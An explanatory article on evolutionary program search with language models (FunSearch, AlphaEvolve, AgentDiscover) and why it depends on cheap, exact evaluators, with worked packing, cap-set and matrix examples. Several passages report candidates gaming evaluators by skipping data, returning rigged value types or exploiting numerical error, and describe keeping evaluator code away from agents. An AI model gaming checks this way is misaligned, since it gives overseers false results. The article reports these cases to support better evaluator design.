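# Why automated algorithm discovery depends on cheap, exact evaluators

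## How does automated algorithm discovery work?

Automated algorithm discovery is the use of software to find new algorithms, or new mathematical objects that a short program can generate, without a person designing each attempt. It grew out of genetic programming, in which researchers have for decades mutated and recombined programs and kept the ones that perform best. The best-known recent systems replace the hand-designed mutations with a large language model. The model rewrites earlier programs, separate software tests and scores each rewrite, and the highest-scoring rewrites go back to the model to build on. This loop is called evolutionary program search. Google DeepMind published the two systems that defined it, FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

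A *candidate* is a program or mathematical object that the search proposes. The *evaluator* is the program or procedure that takes a candidate and returns a *score* and a verdict on whether the candidate is valid. The search tries to raise the score, which much of the literature calls fitness. The *archive* holds past candidates and their scores. An evaluator is *exact* if its verdict is the true answer to the stated question, with no noise or approximation.

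*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as finding a program x with a high score E(x), where E is a fixed evaluator and higher is better, within a budget of B evaluations. The search proposes candidates x₁, x₂, …, x_B in turn, and each proposal may depend on all the earlier candidates and their scores. At the end, the search returns the valid candidate with the highest score. It must be able to run E but doesn't need a formula for E or its derivatives. It runs E up to B times, so evaluation takes roughly B times the compute of one run.

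The method suits problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, gives NP-complete optimisation problems as an example. A computer can measure the quality of a proposed solution in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size), but most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves these problems.

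### One round, on a packing problem

Take the task of placing 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, report that it raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.635. Arranging the circles well is hard. Checking an arrangement takes 104 comparisons with the walls and 325 between pairs of circles, and a sketch of the evaluator fits in about a dozen lines of Python:

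```python
from math import hypot

def evaluate(circles):                  # 26 triples (x, y, r)
    if len(circles) != 26:
        return None
    for x, y, r in circles:
        if not (r > 0 and r <= x <= 1 - r and r <= y <= 1 - r):
            return None                 # sticks out of the square
    for i in range(26):
        for j in range(i):
            (x1, y1, r1), (x2, y2, r2) = circles[i], circles[j]
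            if hypot(x1 - x2, y1 - y2) < r1 + r2:
                return None             # two circles overlap
    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles)
```

Here `None` marks an invalid candidate. The evaluator is exact except for floating-point rounding, which can make it reject valid packings. For example, Python computes 0.3 − 0.1 as slightly less than 0.2, so this code would reject two circles of radius 0.1 that exactly touch. Shrinking every radius by a billionth fixes this. Adding a small tolerance to the evaluator would also fix it, but would admit packings with tiny overlaps.

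A candidate can be the list of 78 coordinates and radii, a program that constructs the packing from scratch, or a program that searches for a good packing within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the problem. For many mathematical problems, they evolved search programs that each started from the best construction so far and ran for a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. Suppose here that candidates are programs that construct a packing, and that the archive holds only one. It places 26 circles of radius 1/12 on a six-by-six grid, leaving ten positions empty, and scores 26/12, or about 2.167.

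Each round begins by choosing parents, the earlier candidates on which the model will build. FunSearch draws parents at random but favours high scores. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then picks group i with probability proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At T = 0.1, FunSearch's starting value, a packing that scores 2.541 would be about 42 times as likely to become a parent as the grid at 2.167. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked.

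The system then builds the prompt. FunSearch pastes in two parents, the lower-scoring one first, and labels them as versions 0 and 1 of the same function. It then adds the header of version 2, without a body, for the model to complete. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain several earlier programs with their scores, the program to revise, instructions, and any background the user supplies, such as equations or research papers.

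Next the model writes a new candidate, either in full or, for longer code, as edits to particular passages. In the packing task, it might propose a five-by-five grid of circles of radius 0.1, with a small 26th circle in the gap between four of them. It could just as easily propose the same layout with the 25 large circles enlarged to radius 0.105, and include a fluent comment to justify the larger size.

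The system runs the new program in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it off the internet and stops it if it exceeds its limits. The supplement to the FunSearch paper gives FunSearch's default limits as 30 seconds per test and 2 gigabytes of memory. The evaluator then scores the output. The first proposal is valid and scores 25 × 0.1 + 0.041, or 2.541. The second fails because neighbouring centres are only 0.2 apart and the two radii now add up to 0.21.

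In the last step, FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed their limits or produce invalid output, and stores the rest in the archive with their scores for later rounds. A run repeats the whole cycle thousands or millions of times, with many model calls and evaluations running in parallel.

A search that always built on its current best candidate could easily get stuck on variations of a single idea, so both systems keep the archive varied. The *islands* method divides the archive into several populations that evolve separately. FunSearch kept ten islands. Every four hours, it emptied the five whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. *MAP-Elites* sorts candidates into niches by some feature, such as the number of different radii in a packing, and keeps the best in each. AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both methods.

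### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolves one short function inside a human-written program skeleton. The skeleton might build an object piece by piece, while the evolving function sets each piece's priority. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used the system to find new constructions, meaning explicit mathematical objects whose existence proves a bound. They also used it to find heuristics for packing items into bins. A heuristic is a rule that gives good but not provably best solutions to a class of problems.

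The method depended on evaluating a large number of programs. According to the paper's supplement, reproducing one of the experiments, with about two million programs, would take an estimated two days on 15 graphics processors for the model and 160 parallel evaluators, and would cost $800 to $1,400. That leaves less than 14 seconds of evaluation per program on average. If each evaluation took 20 minutes, the same evaluators would need almost six months.

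AlphaEvolve widened the method in several directions, which Novikov and colleagues set out in a comparison of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | an entire file, up to hundreds of lines, any language |
| Evaluation time | at most 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
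| Metrics it can optimise | one | several at once |
| Language model | small; no benefit from larger ones | frontier models, with a benefit |

A search that needs a thousandth as many samples can spend a thousand times as long evaluating each one. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, but at that rate a thousand candidates take 100,000 compute-hours. AlphaEvolve therefore made slower evaluators practical mainly for organisations with a great deal of hardware. Its ability to handle several metrics also turned out to be useful when only one of them matters. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs which excel on different metrics give the model more varied material to work from.

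AlphaEvolve also offers staged evaluation, which the white paper calls an evaluation cascade. The user orders the tests by difficulty, starting with small, quick ones, and a candidate goes on to the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Suppose the first test takes one minute, the full test takes 100, and one candidate in ten passes the first. The average time per candidate then falls from 100 minutes to 11. This works only if the quick test ranks candidates roughly as the full test would. Otherwise, the cascade discards good candidates before they reach the full test.

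### Why the evaluator carries the weight

A language model's proposals are often wrong, and the wrong ones read much like the right ones. When it announced FunSearch, Google DeepMind (2023) named this tendency to "hallucinate" as the difficulty in using models to make verifiably correct discoveries. In the packing example, the oversized circles come with a fluent justification, and only comparing 0.2 with 0.21 reveals the error. Romera-Paredes and colleagues treat the model as a source of diverse, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The best ideas can be very rare, and only four of 140 FunSearch runs on one hard problem in combinatorics reached the record result. Every proposal therefore has to be checked, which people could not do.

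Errors also do more harm in a loop than in a single exchange with a model, because each candidate that enters the archive becomes material for later prompts. If a flawed candidate gets a falsely high score, the loop produces more variants of it. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can search for many steps because it uses code and programmatic evaluators, which reject most hallucinated ideas.

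The language model and the feedback from earlier results also contribute to the search's success. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with random mutations of their own design, the search levelled off well short of its target, even after 50 million programs. In another experiment, described in the supplement, they kept the model but gave it only the initial prompt every time, so earlier results no longer influenced what it wrote. None of those runs found the full-size object they were looking for, which the complete system found in two runs out of five. AlphaEvolve also did worse without evolution, and when it used only a small model. All of these experiments kept the evaluator, so they measure what the model and the feedback add, but not how much a worse evaluator would worsen the results.

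The method can only attempt problems that have an automated evaluator. Novikov and colleagues call this the main limitation of AlphaEvolve because only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. They write that it "puts tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), similarly describes the system as applicable to any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can verify automatically.

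Within that limit, the uses have become varied. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the first year, reports a 30% cut in errors when detecting genetic variants and a neural network for planning electricity grids that now finds feasible solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, as Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note in an update to their launch post. Although these results are in biology and power engineering, software can compute both the error rate and the success rate without a new laboratory experiment for each candidate.

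### Agents that direct the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people set the rules for choosing parents before the run, and the model receives only what those rules select. Several 2026 designs give some or all of these choices to a coding agent, a language model that can run code and use tools over many steps. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe how much control each design gives the agent. In AlgoEvo, the agent decides when to inspect, edit or evaluate code, but a fixed rule still picks the earlier design that guides each step. Vesper's agents can access the archive, but an island scheme chooses the parent before the agent starts. In CORAL, long-running agents choose both what to retrieve and where to search next.

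Farahbakhsh and colleagues' own system, AgentDiscover, also lets the agent direct the search. The agent queries an archive of all earlier ideas and candidates, writes its own tools and runs trial experiments before it submits anything. MAP-Elites, which was built into older systems, becomes an optional database query that returns the best candidate under each idea. When progress stalls, the agent records a lesson and ends its session, and a fresh agent takes over with the same archive. On eleven mathematical and systems problems, Farahbakhsh and colleagues allowed each run at most 100 submissions, whereas FunSearch tried millions of programs.

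The agent submits its program to a server, which runs a copy in a separate container and returns the score. The evaluator's code never enters the agent's workspace. Farahbakhsh and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from tampering with its evaluator. They had reason to be cautious, since several evaluators they took from earlier work gave high scores to programs that did not do the task.

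## Which problems have evaluators that search can use?

A problem can have an automatic evaluator and still be a poor fit for evolutionary program search. The evaluator may take a week to score a program, give the same program a different score each time, measure something other than what the researchers want, or give a high score to a program that does nothing useful. These four faults have different remedies, so it helps to rate evaluators on each one separately.

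*Cost* is the computing, money and elapsed time that one evaluation takes. *Noise* is how much the score varies across repeated runs on the same candidate. *Exactness* is how closely the score, averaged over repeated runs, matches what the researchers want. *Gameability* is how easily a bad candidate can get a good score.

An evaluator that is exact for every possible candidate cannot be gamed. But most evaluators are accurate only for the kinds of candidate their designers had in mind, and a search will produce other kinds. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, found this when they searched for cheap routes for copying data between clouds. When the language model was free to rewrite the whole program, some candidates skipped part of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%. Because the simulator was deterministic, running it again would have given the same false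 score.

A test on a real battery has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Charging and discharging a cell until it wears out measures its lifetime directly, so a charging schedule that ruins cells is unlikely to score well. But the test takes weeks, and two cells from the same batch won't last equally long.

A check that works well on clean data can also fail on noisy data. *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (2026) covers equation discovery, in which software infers the equation behind a set of measurements. At 1% noise, 20% of the results were false and 44% were inconclusive. At 10% noise, 72% were false and 12% were inconclusive, so the extra noise mostly produced wrong answers when inconclusive ones would have been more useful.

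Ratings also depend on the purpose. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than the previous best. Counting multiplications is an exact evaluator if the goal is to use as few as possible, but only a rough guide to which program runs fastest on a particular chip, because additions and memory access also take time.

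Even when the rule is exact, the code that applies it may have bugs that candidates can exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes candidates that raised their scores by returning an unexpected type of value. The circle-packing evaluator sketched earlier has the same weakness if it receives Python objects directly from the candidate. A candidate could return "radii" that are instances of a class it defines, written so that every comparison comes out in its favour. Converting each value to an ordinary number before checking it would prevent this.

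### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), proposed a general rule about which tasks AI will master. The ease of training AI on a task, he wrote, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He offers no scale for either quantity, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. He does break verifiability down into five properties:

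1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The check has low noise, by which Wei means that it tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, beyond passing or failing them.

Speed and parallel checking, which Wei lists separately, both affect how quickly a search can check many candidates. His "low noise" combines noise with exactness, but averaging over repeated runs fixes only the noise. His list has no separate entry for gameability. A check could track quality closely across thousands of ordinary solutions and still have a loophole that a search would find.

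Wei predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years". His example is one of AlphaEvolve's problems, which asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can quickly confirm that the 11 hexagons fit and measure the outer one, but it can't confirm that no smaller outer hexagon would work, which the problem also requires. A search could therefore break the record several times without anyone knowing whether it had solved the problem.

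As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, so their history can't show that verifiability made the difference. His argument about the mechanism is more persuasive. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and fast, reliable checks allow more of them, with more information in each.

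That mechanism applies to training, which changes the model. FunSearch left its model unchanged and used the evaluator to find a good program for one problem. Wei considers AlphaEvolve perhaps the best public example of exploiting easy verification, and says it can "overfit" to a single problem without harm because one answer to an unsolved scientific question may be all we want. This holds for constructions, but a heuristic still has to work on instances that the search never saw.

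The other properties differ in importance between training and search. Checks that take minutes or hours would slow training badly, but they are often practical for a search that needs only a few thousand of them. Graded scores matter more in search. Wei notes that a pass/fail check can still give training a graded signal, because the trainer can average the results over many examples. A search for one proof of one theorem has nothing comparable to average. Every attempt scores zero until one succeeds, so the scores don't indicate which failed attempt came closest.

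Romera-Paredes and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2023 from their experience with FunSearch. They wrote that it worked best on problems with an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures the size of an improvement, and an isolated piece of code to evolve inside a skeleton. One suitable problem they gave was MAX-SAT, where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy as many of a list of logical conditions as possible. A candidate that satisfies 91 conditions scores higher than one that satisfies 90. They put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no clear way to score a partial proof. This limit applies to FunSearch's kind of search, whereas a model that trains on thousands of theorems can learn from pass/fail verdicts in the way Wei describes.

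People can also make a problem more suitable for search. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise, which take work to prepare once but make every later check quick. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, written for AlphaEvolve's customers, similarly recommends a score that software can compute without human judgement, ideally in ten minutes or less. It lists four ways to get one: apply a formula to the candidate's output, time the code on real hardware, run a deterministic simulation, or test a trained model on data kept out of its training. Customers often combine two of these, using a fast method to score candidates during the search and a slower one to recheck the best. If none of the four produces a number, the customer first has to build a surrogate or simulation that does.

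### How long one evaluation takes

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems with three engineering problems. The paper describes a search system, also called Janus, for problems with slow evaluators. The last column below shows how many full evaluations one machine or battery tester could finish in a week, calculated from the paper's times.

| Problem | What the evaluator does | Time per evaluation | Evaluations in a week |
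|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 4×4 matrices | checks the algebra exactly and counts multiplications | about 0.7 milliseconds | 864 million |
| Fitting spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions | checks the spacing of all 593 spheres | about 0.62 seconds | 975,000 |
| Designing a cavity that traps light | simulates the light in three dimensions | about 10 hours | 16 |
| Controlling congestion in a data centre | simulates 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 computers | 11–27 hours | 6–15 |
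| Charging a battery in ten minutes | charges and discharges a real cell | about 4 days | 1 |

The mathematical rows overstate the contrast for a search, because Liu and colleagues timed the check on a finished result. AlphaEvolve's candidates for the matrix problem were search algorithms, and each had to run before there was anything to check. Novikov and colleagues mention a limit of 1,000 seconds for some mathematical problems. If each candidate runs that long, one machine gets through 604 in a week, which is about 36 times as fast as the light simulation. Comparing the final checks alone would suggest a factor of about 50 million.

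The four-day battery figure, by contrast, understates how long a full test takes. Liu and colleagues list two versions of the test, an early reading after 100 cycles and a full run to failure. Four days fits the early reading, at just under an hour per cycle. At that rate, running a cell that survives 1,000 cycles to failure would take 40 days, so the four-day test is faster but less exact.

More machines can partly make up for slow evaluations. Running light simulations for all 100 submissions that AgentDiscover allows would take about six weeks on one machine and ten hours on 100 machines. But if all 100 ran at once, no candidate could build on another's score. Novikov and colleagues similarly note that slow evaluations limit how many successive changes AlphaEvolve can apply, unless each evaluation is split across machines.

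A run on Google's commercial service can last at most seven days, with up to 30 candidates in progress at a time and 100,000 in total, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. If each evaluation takes ten minutes, a run can test about 30,000 candidates. It can test 480 with the ten-hour light simulation, in 16 successive rounds, but only 30 with the battery test, because a second round can't finish within the week.

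### The case for computer systems research

Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that systems research as a whole has the right kind of evaluator. The field designs networks, databases, operating systems and similar infrastructure, and much of its work aims to make them faster or cheaper. In the group's brief survey of five leading conferences, over a third of the papers had an algorithm that improves performance as their main contribution.

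*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) argues that computer systems research is well suited to automated search. Researchers can find out whether a new scheduler is faster by running it on representative work and timing it. They can usually check correctness just as directly, for example by confirming that a load balancer has assigned every task or that a router has forwarded every packet. The code that needs to change is often short enough for a person to read and understand. The field also already relies on simulators, which let researchers test many ideas without building each one into a real system.

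*Let the Barbarians In* tested three open-source search frameworks on ten research problems, with 100 iterations per run. Each run took about one to eight hours and cost at most $30. One search produced a method for spreading an AI model's work across graphics processors that balanced the load as well as the best known method and ran 13 times as fast. On the problem of copying data between clouds, some candidate programs skipped part of the data, and none of the legitimate programs beat the published method.

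The claim about correctness is the weakest part of the argument. A test that all the data has arrived is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it, and the data-copying evaluator evidently lacked one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that simulators that are accurate and need little compute are hard to build for operating systems and databases. How accurate a simulator needs to be also depends on what the search will try. A simulator that ranks ten familiar schedulers correctly may rank a new one wrongly if it behaves differently from those ten.

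The group also names problems that it considers unsuitable:

- Some changes involve many interacting parts. An example is a consensus protocol, which keeps many computers in agreement even when some of them fail. Cheng and colleagues blame the difficulty on how much code the models of 2025 could handle.
- Some candidates are easy to time but hard to check for correctness. A database can run a query in many ways, and no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewrite will always return the same results. Certain rewrites, such as changing the order in which the database joins tables, are provably safe, so a search can stay within those.
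- Some evaluations cost too much. Compressing the weights of an AI model took more than 12 hours per cycle, which would mean at least 50 days for 100 cycles in a row.
- Some problems already have good solvers. If researchers can state a problem as an integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem, existing software will probably do better than an evolutionary search.

Only the middle two exclusions concern the evaluator. A problem that already has a solver may have a perfect evaluator and still gain little from this kind of search.

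### Expensive checks and missing standards

People call a task "hard to verify" for at least two unrelated reasons, which the essay *benchmarking real work* separates. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to check whether someone has achieved it. More money and time can help with a difficult check, but they don't clarify an unclear goal.

When the goal is clear, we can estimate how long checking will take. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for repeated sampling with a perfect verifier. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is about 1 − e^(−pk). For p = 1/1,000, a 95% chance of success requires about 3,000 attempts. Checking them takes 50 minutes at one second per check. At ten hours per check, it takes 30,000 hours, which is nearly three and a half years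 on one machine or under two weeks on 100.

Adding machines can't speed up some checks. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test. A larger trial would make the result less noisy, but the participants would still have to follow the diet for years.

A different problem arises when a task has no agreed standard for judging answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that no deterministic verifier can be fully accurate on tasks where people disagree about which answers are acceptable. Suppose two people make the same request, and one accepts an answer that the other rejects. A deterministic verifier that sees only the request and the answer must give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong for one of them. A task can have many acceptable answers without this problem, as long as the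 request determines which ones they are.

Google Cloud suggests that customers who can recognise a better result but can't write a formula for it have an expert pick the better output from each of a series of pairs. The customer then fits a statistical model to those choices and uses its prediction as the score. This score takes little compute and has no noise, but it only predicts what one expert would prefer, and the search may produce outputs very different from any the expert saw. Google Cloud advises against using a language model's ratings directly as the score, calling them slow, noisy and "quick to reward-hack".

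A single piece of research can involve both kinds of difficulty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, discusses programs that propose mathematical inequalities. A computer can test each inequality against a table of known objects, and a single counterexample refutes it, but people must still judge whether the surviving inequalities are interesting. In other sciences, according to the survey, the hardest case is a new hypothesis with no matching published result, no existing data and no test that anyone can run yet. There is a standard for whether the hypothesis is true, but the only way to check is to do the research, and competent scientists may disagree about whether it deserves the effort.

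Both difficulties are worst in conceptual research, such as developing a new theory or choosing a research direction. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter, and that only time and the idea's effects in the world can. If so, the feedback may arrive years later, and people may still disagree about what it means.

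The table below rates ten kinds of problem on the four axes. The ratings are rough and assume a typical evaluator for each kind, so a better evaluator could improve them.

| Problem | Cost per evaluation | Noise | Does the score equal what is wanted? | Can a bad candidate score well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets (large sets of points with no three in a line, in a grid that wraps around) | seconds | none | yes, for the size of the set found | only through a bug in the evaluator |
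| Formal proofs | seconds to minutes | none | yes, for the theorem as written, but only pass or fail | rarely; a misstated theorem may have a trivial proof |
| GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) | seconds to minutes | moderate, because timings vary | for the hardware and inputs tested | yes, if the correctness tests have gaps |
| Cloud scheduling in a simulator | minutes | none with fixed inputs | as far as the simulator and workloads match real use | yes, if the simulator omits a constraint |
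| Data-centre congestion control | 11–27 hours at full scale | some, from random traffic | approximately | yes, by exploiting simplifications |
| Training recipes for AI models | hours to weeks | moderate, from random starting points | small runs only approximate large ones | yes, by fitting the test data too closely |
| Chip design | minutes to hours in software; months to manufacture | low in software | yes for logic; speed and power are estimates | yes, where the estimates are wrong |
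| Battery charging | 4 days for an early reading; weeks to failure | moderate, because cells differ | closely, if the test runs to failure | unlikely in a full test |
| Wet-lab biology (experiments on cells or molecules) | days to weeks | high | for the quantity measured, which may not predict effects in a patient | sometimes, by interfering with the measurement |
| Conceptual research | months to years | high, because judges disagree | no agreed standard | yes, by sounding convincing |

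## Why do mathematical constructions suit automated search?

Many open problems in mathematics are about how large, small or dense something can be. A single valid example proves a bound on the answer. For instance, a set of 512 points with the required property proves that the largest such set has at least 512 points. The proof doesn't depend on how the example was found, so mathematicians can accept a construction from an unreliable source, such as a language model, as long as they can check it.

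### Checking a cap set

The cap set problem asks how many points a set can have in a given number of dimensions if no three of them lie on a line. Such a set is called a cap set. The points come from a grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic wraps around, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line if their coordinates add up to zero in every position.

Take the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 in two dimensions. Any two points have exactly one partner that completes a line, because only one value in each position brings the sum to zero. For 01 and 11, the first coordinates add up to 1 and need a 2, and the second add up to 2 and need a 1, so the partner is 21. The full check covers six pairs:

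| Pair | Partner that would complete a line |
|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 02 |
| 00 and 10 | 20 |
| 00 and 11 | 22 |
| 01 and 10 | 22 |
| 01 and 11 | 21 |
| 10 and 11 | 12 |

None of these partners is in the set, so the four points form a cap set, and the largest cap set in two dimensions has at least four points.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The evaluator runs the same check on all 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, computing each pair's partner and looking it up in the set. This takes a computer a fraction of a second. Finding the set is much harder, because the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points and there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them.

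### Multiplication schemes and touching spheres

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Other schemes use fewer by multiplying weighted sums of one matrix's entries by weighted sums of the other's, then combining the products into the entries of the answer. Strassen's method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications, so applying it twice to 4×4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49, while AlphaEvolve's scheme takes 48.

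The evaluator checks the scheme against a 16×16×16 table called a tensor. Each position stands for one entry of the first matrix, one entry of the second and one entry of the answer. It holds a 1 if the product of the first two is a term in the third, and a 0 otherwise, so the table has 64 ones and 4,032 zeros. Each of the 48 multiplications contributes its own table, built from its weights. If these 48 tables add up to the first table at all 4,096 positions, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices and doesn't need testing on examples. Novikov and colleagues rounded the weights to whole and half numbers, which computers can store exactly.

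The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known value in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 60 degrees apart, measured from the centre of the central sphere. Computing angles would introduce rounding errors, but the evaluator can compare distances instead. The configuration that Liu and colleagues timed consists of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, each giving the direction of one outer sphere from the origin. If no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin, then in the triangle formed by any two points and the origin, the side between the points is at least as long as the other two, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. The squared lengths are whole numbers, so the evaluator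 can compare them exactly for all 175,528 pairs.

The search itself needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no check scores all invalid attempts the same, however close they are to valid. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used such a score for kissing numbers in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. For every overlapping pair of spheres, the evaluator adds a penalty equal to the depth of the overlap. A total of zero means a valid configuration. Floating-point arithmetic often gets only close to zero, but a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for them to prove that an exact solution exists nearby.

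### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and two co-authors tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some were open, and others had known answers that served as tests. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved it on several. In the earlier white paper, it had improved the best known result on about a fifth of more than fifty problems.

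A very fast evaluator also helps conventional methods, which makes them harder for a language model to beat. An ordinary local search can change one edge of a graph and rescore the result vast numbers of times while a language model writes a single program. Georgiev and colleagues argue that searching among programs partly makes up for this, because many of the best objects are regular enough for a short program to generate, while countless mediocre ones are not. They also evolved search programs with a fixed time limit, as in the white paper, an approach they call *search mode*. One slow call to the model can then lead to millions of fast checks. On one problem in analysis, this approach beat the published bound for a few dollars in calls to a small model.

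The table compares some of AlphaEvolve's results with the best from other work at the time.

| Problem | Best from other work | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 (side length) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Largest polyhedron with n corners on a sphere (volume) | published list of about 130 cases | matched the first 60 or so, improved none |
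| Probability that twice one random number exceeds the sum of three others, for the best choice of distribution | 0.4007 | 0.389 |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 200, or 380 with a hint |

The last row shows that a fast, exact evaluator doesn't guarantee success. A sequence has discrepancy 2 if its running total never goes beyond 2 in either direction, whether you add every term, every second term, every third term and so on. A program can check this exactly and almost instantly, and Georgiev and colleagues also gave partial credit for coming close to one more valid term. AlphaEvolve still reached only a third of the known maximum length. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that a hint to use a SAT solver, software for satisfying logical conditions, might have helped. They found that AlphaEvolve did best when a smooth score let it improve step by step, and they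 consider it "likely not the right tool" for problems that need deep new ideas.

Human advice also made a large difference. In one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve stalled well short of the best known construction until the prompt mentioned what size was possible. It then found several constructions of that size. In another, it beat the record only after people gave it code for a classical family of sets. The evaluators were the same with and without the advice, so these successes can't be due to the scores alone.

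In *generalizer mode*, a candidate has to produce a construction for any size n, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. One such problem is to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid whose coordinates wrap around at a prime p. For primes with remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 13, that is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. Tests on many primes can't establish the formula for all of them, so Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, Deep Think, to derive a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, to turn it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

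Generalizer mode can also mislead when the question is what happens as n grows without limit. One problem was to find sets of N numbers with few different sums and few different products. The known constructions had about N^1.5 of each, and AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better for primes around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the sets and would disappear in the limit. Every score was correct for the primes tested, but the average did not measure this limiting behavior.

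### When candidates exploit the arithmetic

Cap sets and multiplication schemes are finite, so a program can check every part of them. Many problems in analysis concern functions defined at infinitely many points, so an evaluator may have to approximate those functions.

The first autocorrelation inequality shows how to avoid this. Let f be a function that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The problem asks for the largest constant C such that every f satisfies

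max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ≥ C (∫ f(x) dx)².

Any single function puts an upper limit on C. If f equals 1 on the whole interval, the integral on the right is 1/2 and its square is 1/4. The left side peaks at 1/2, so C can be at most 2. A better choice of f lowers the limit to π/2, or about 1.571, once conjectured to be the answer. Later work lowered it to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5032. In October 2026, Farahbakhsh and colleagues reported that AgentDiscover had improved the best published bound again.

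AlphaEvolve's candidates for this problem were step functions, which are constant on each of many equal intervals. For such a function, the graph of the inequality's left side against t is made of straight segments, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. The evaluator therefore needs to compute only finitely many sums, and if the step heights are fractions, it can compute them without rounding.

Georgiev and colleagues had learned the value of this restriction from a similar problem, the first they tackled in the project. There they allowed any function and estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function whose integrals were estimated so inaccurately that it got an impossibly high score.

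An evaluator can also accept an invalid construction if it only samples a condition that should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.2)(x − 0.3) passes at all these points, but at x = 0.25 it equals −0.0025. A finer grid would catch this function but miss others with narrower dips. Interval arithmetic avoids this problem by computing with ranges of numbers instead of single points. For x between 0.2 and 0.3, the first factor lies between 0 and 0.1 and the second between −0.1 and 0, so the product lies between −0.01 and 0. The evaluator can't certify that the function is non-negative there, so it rejects it.

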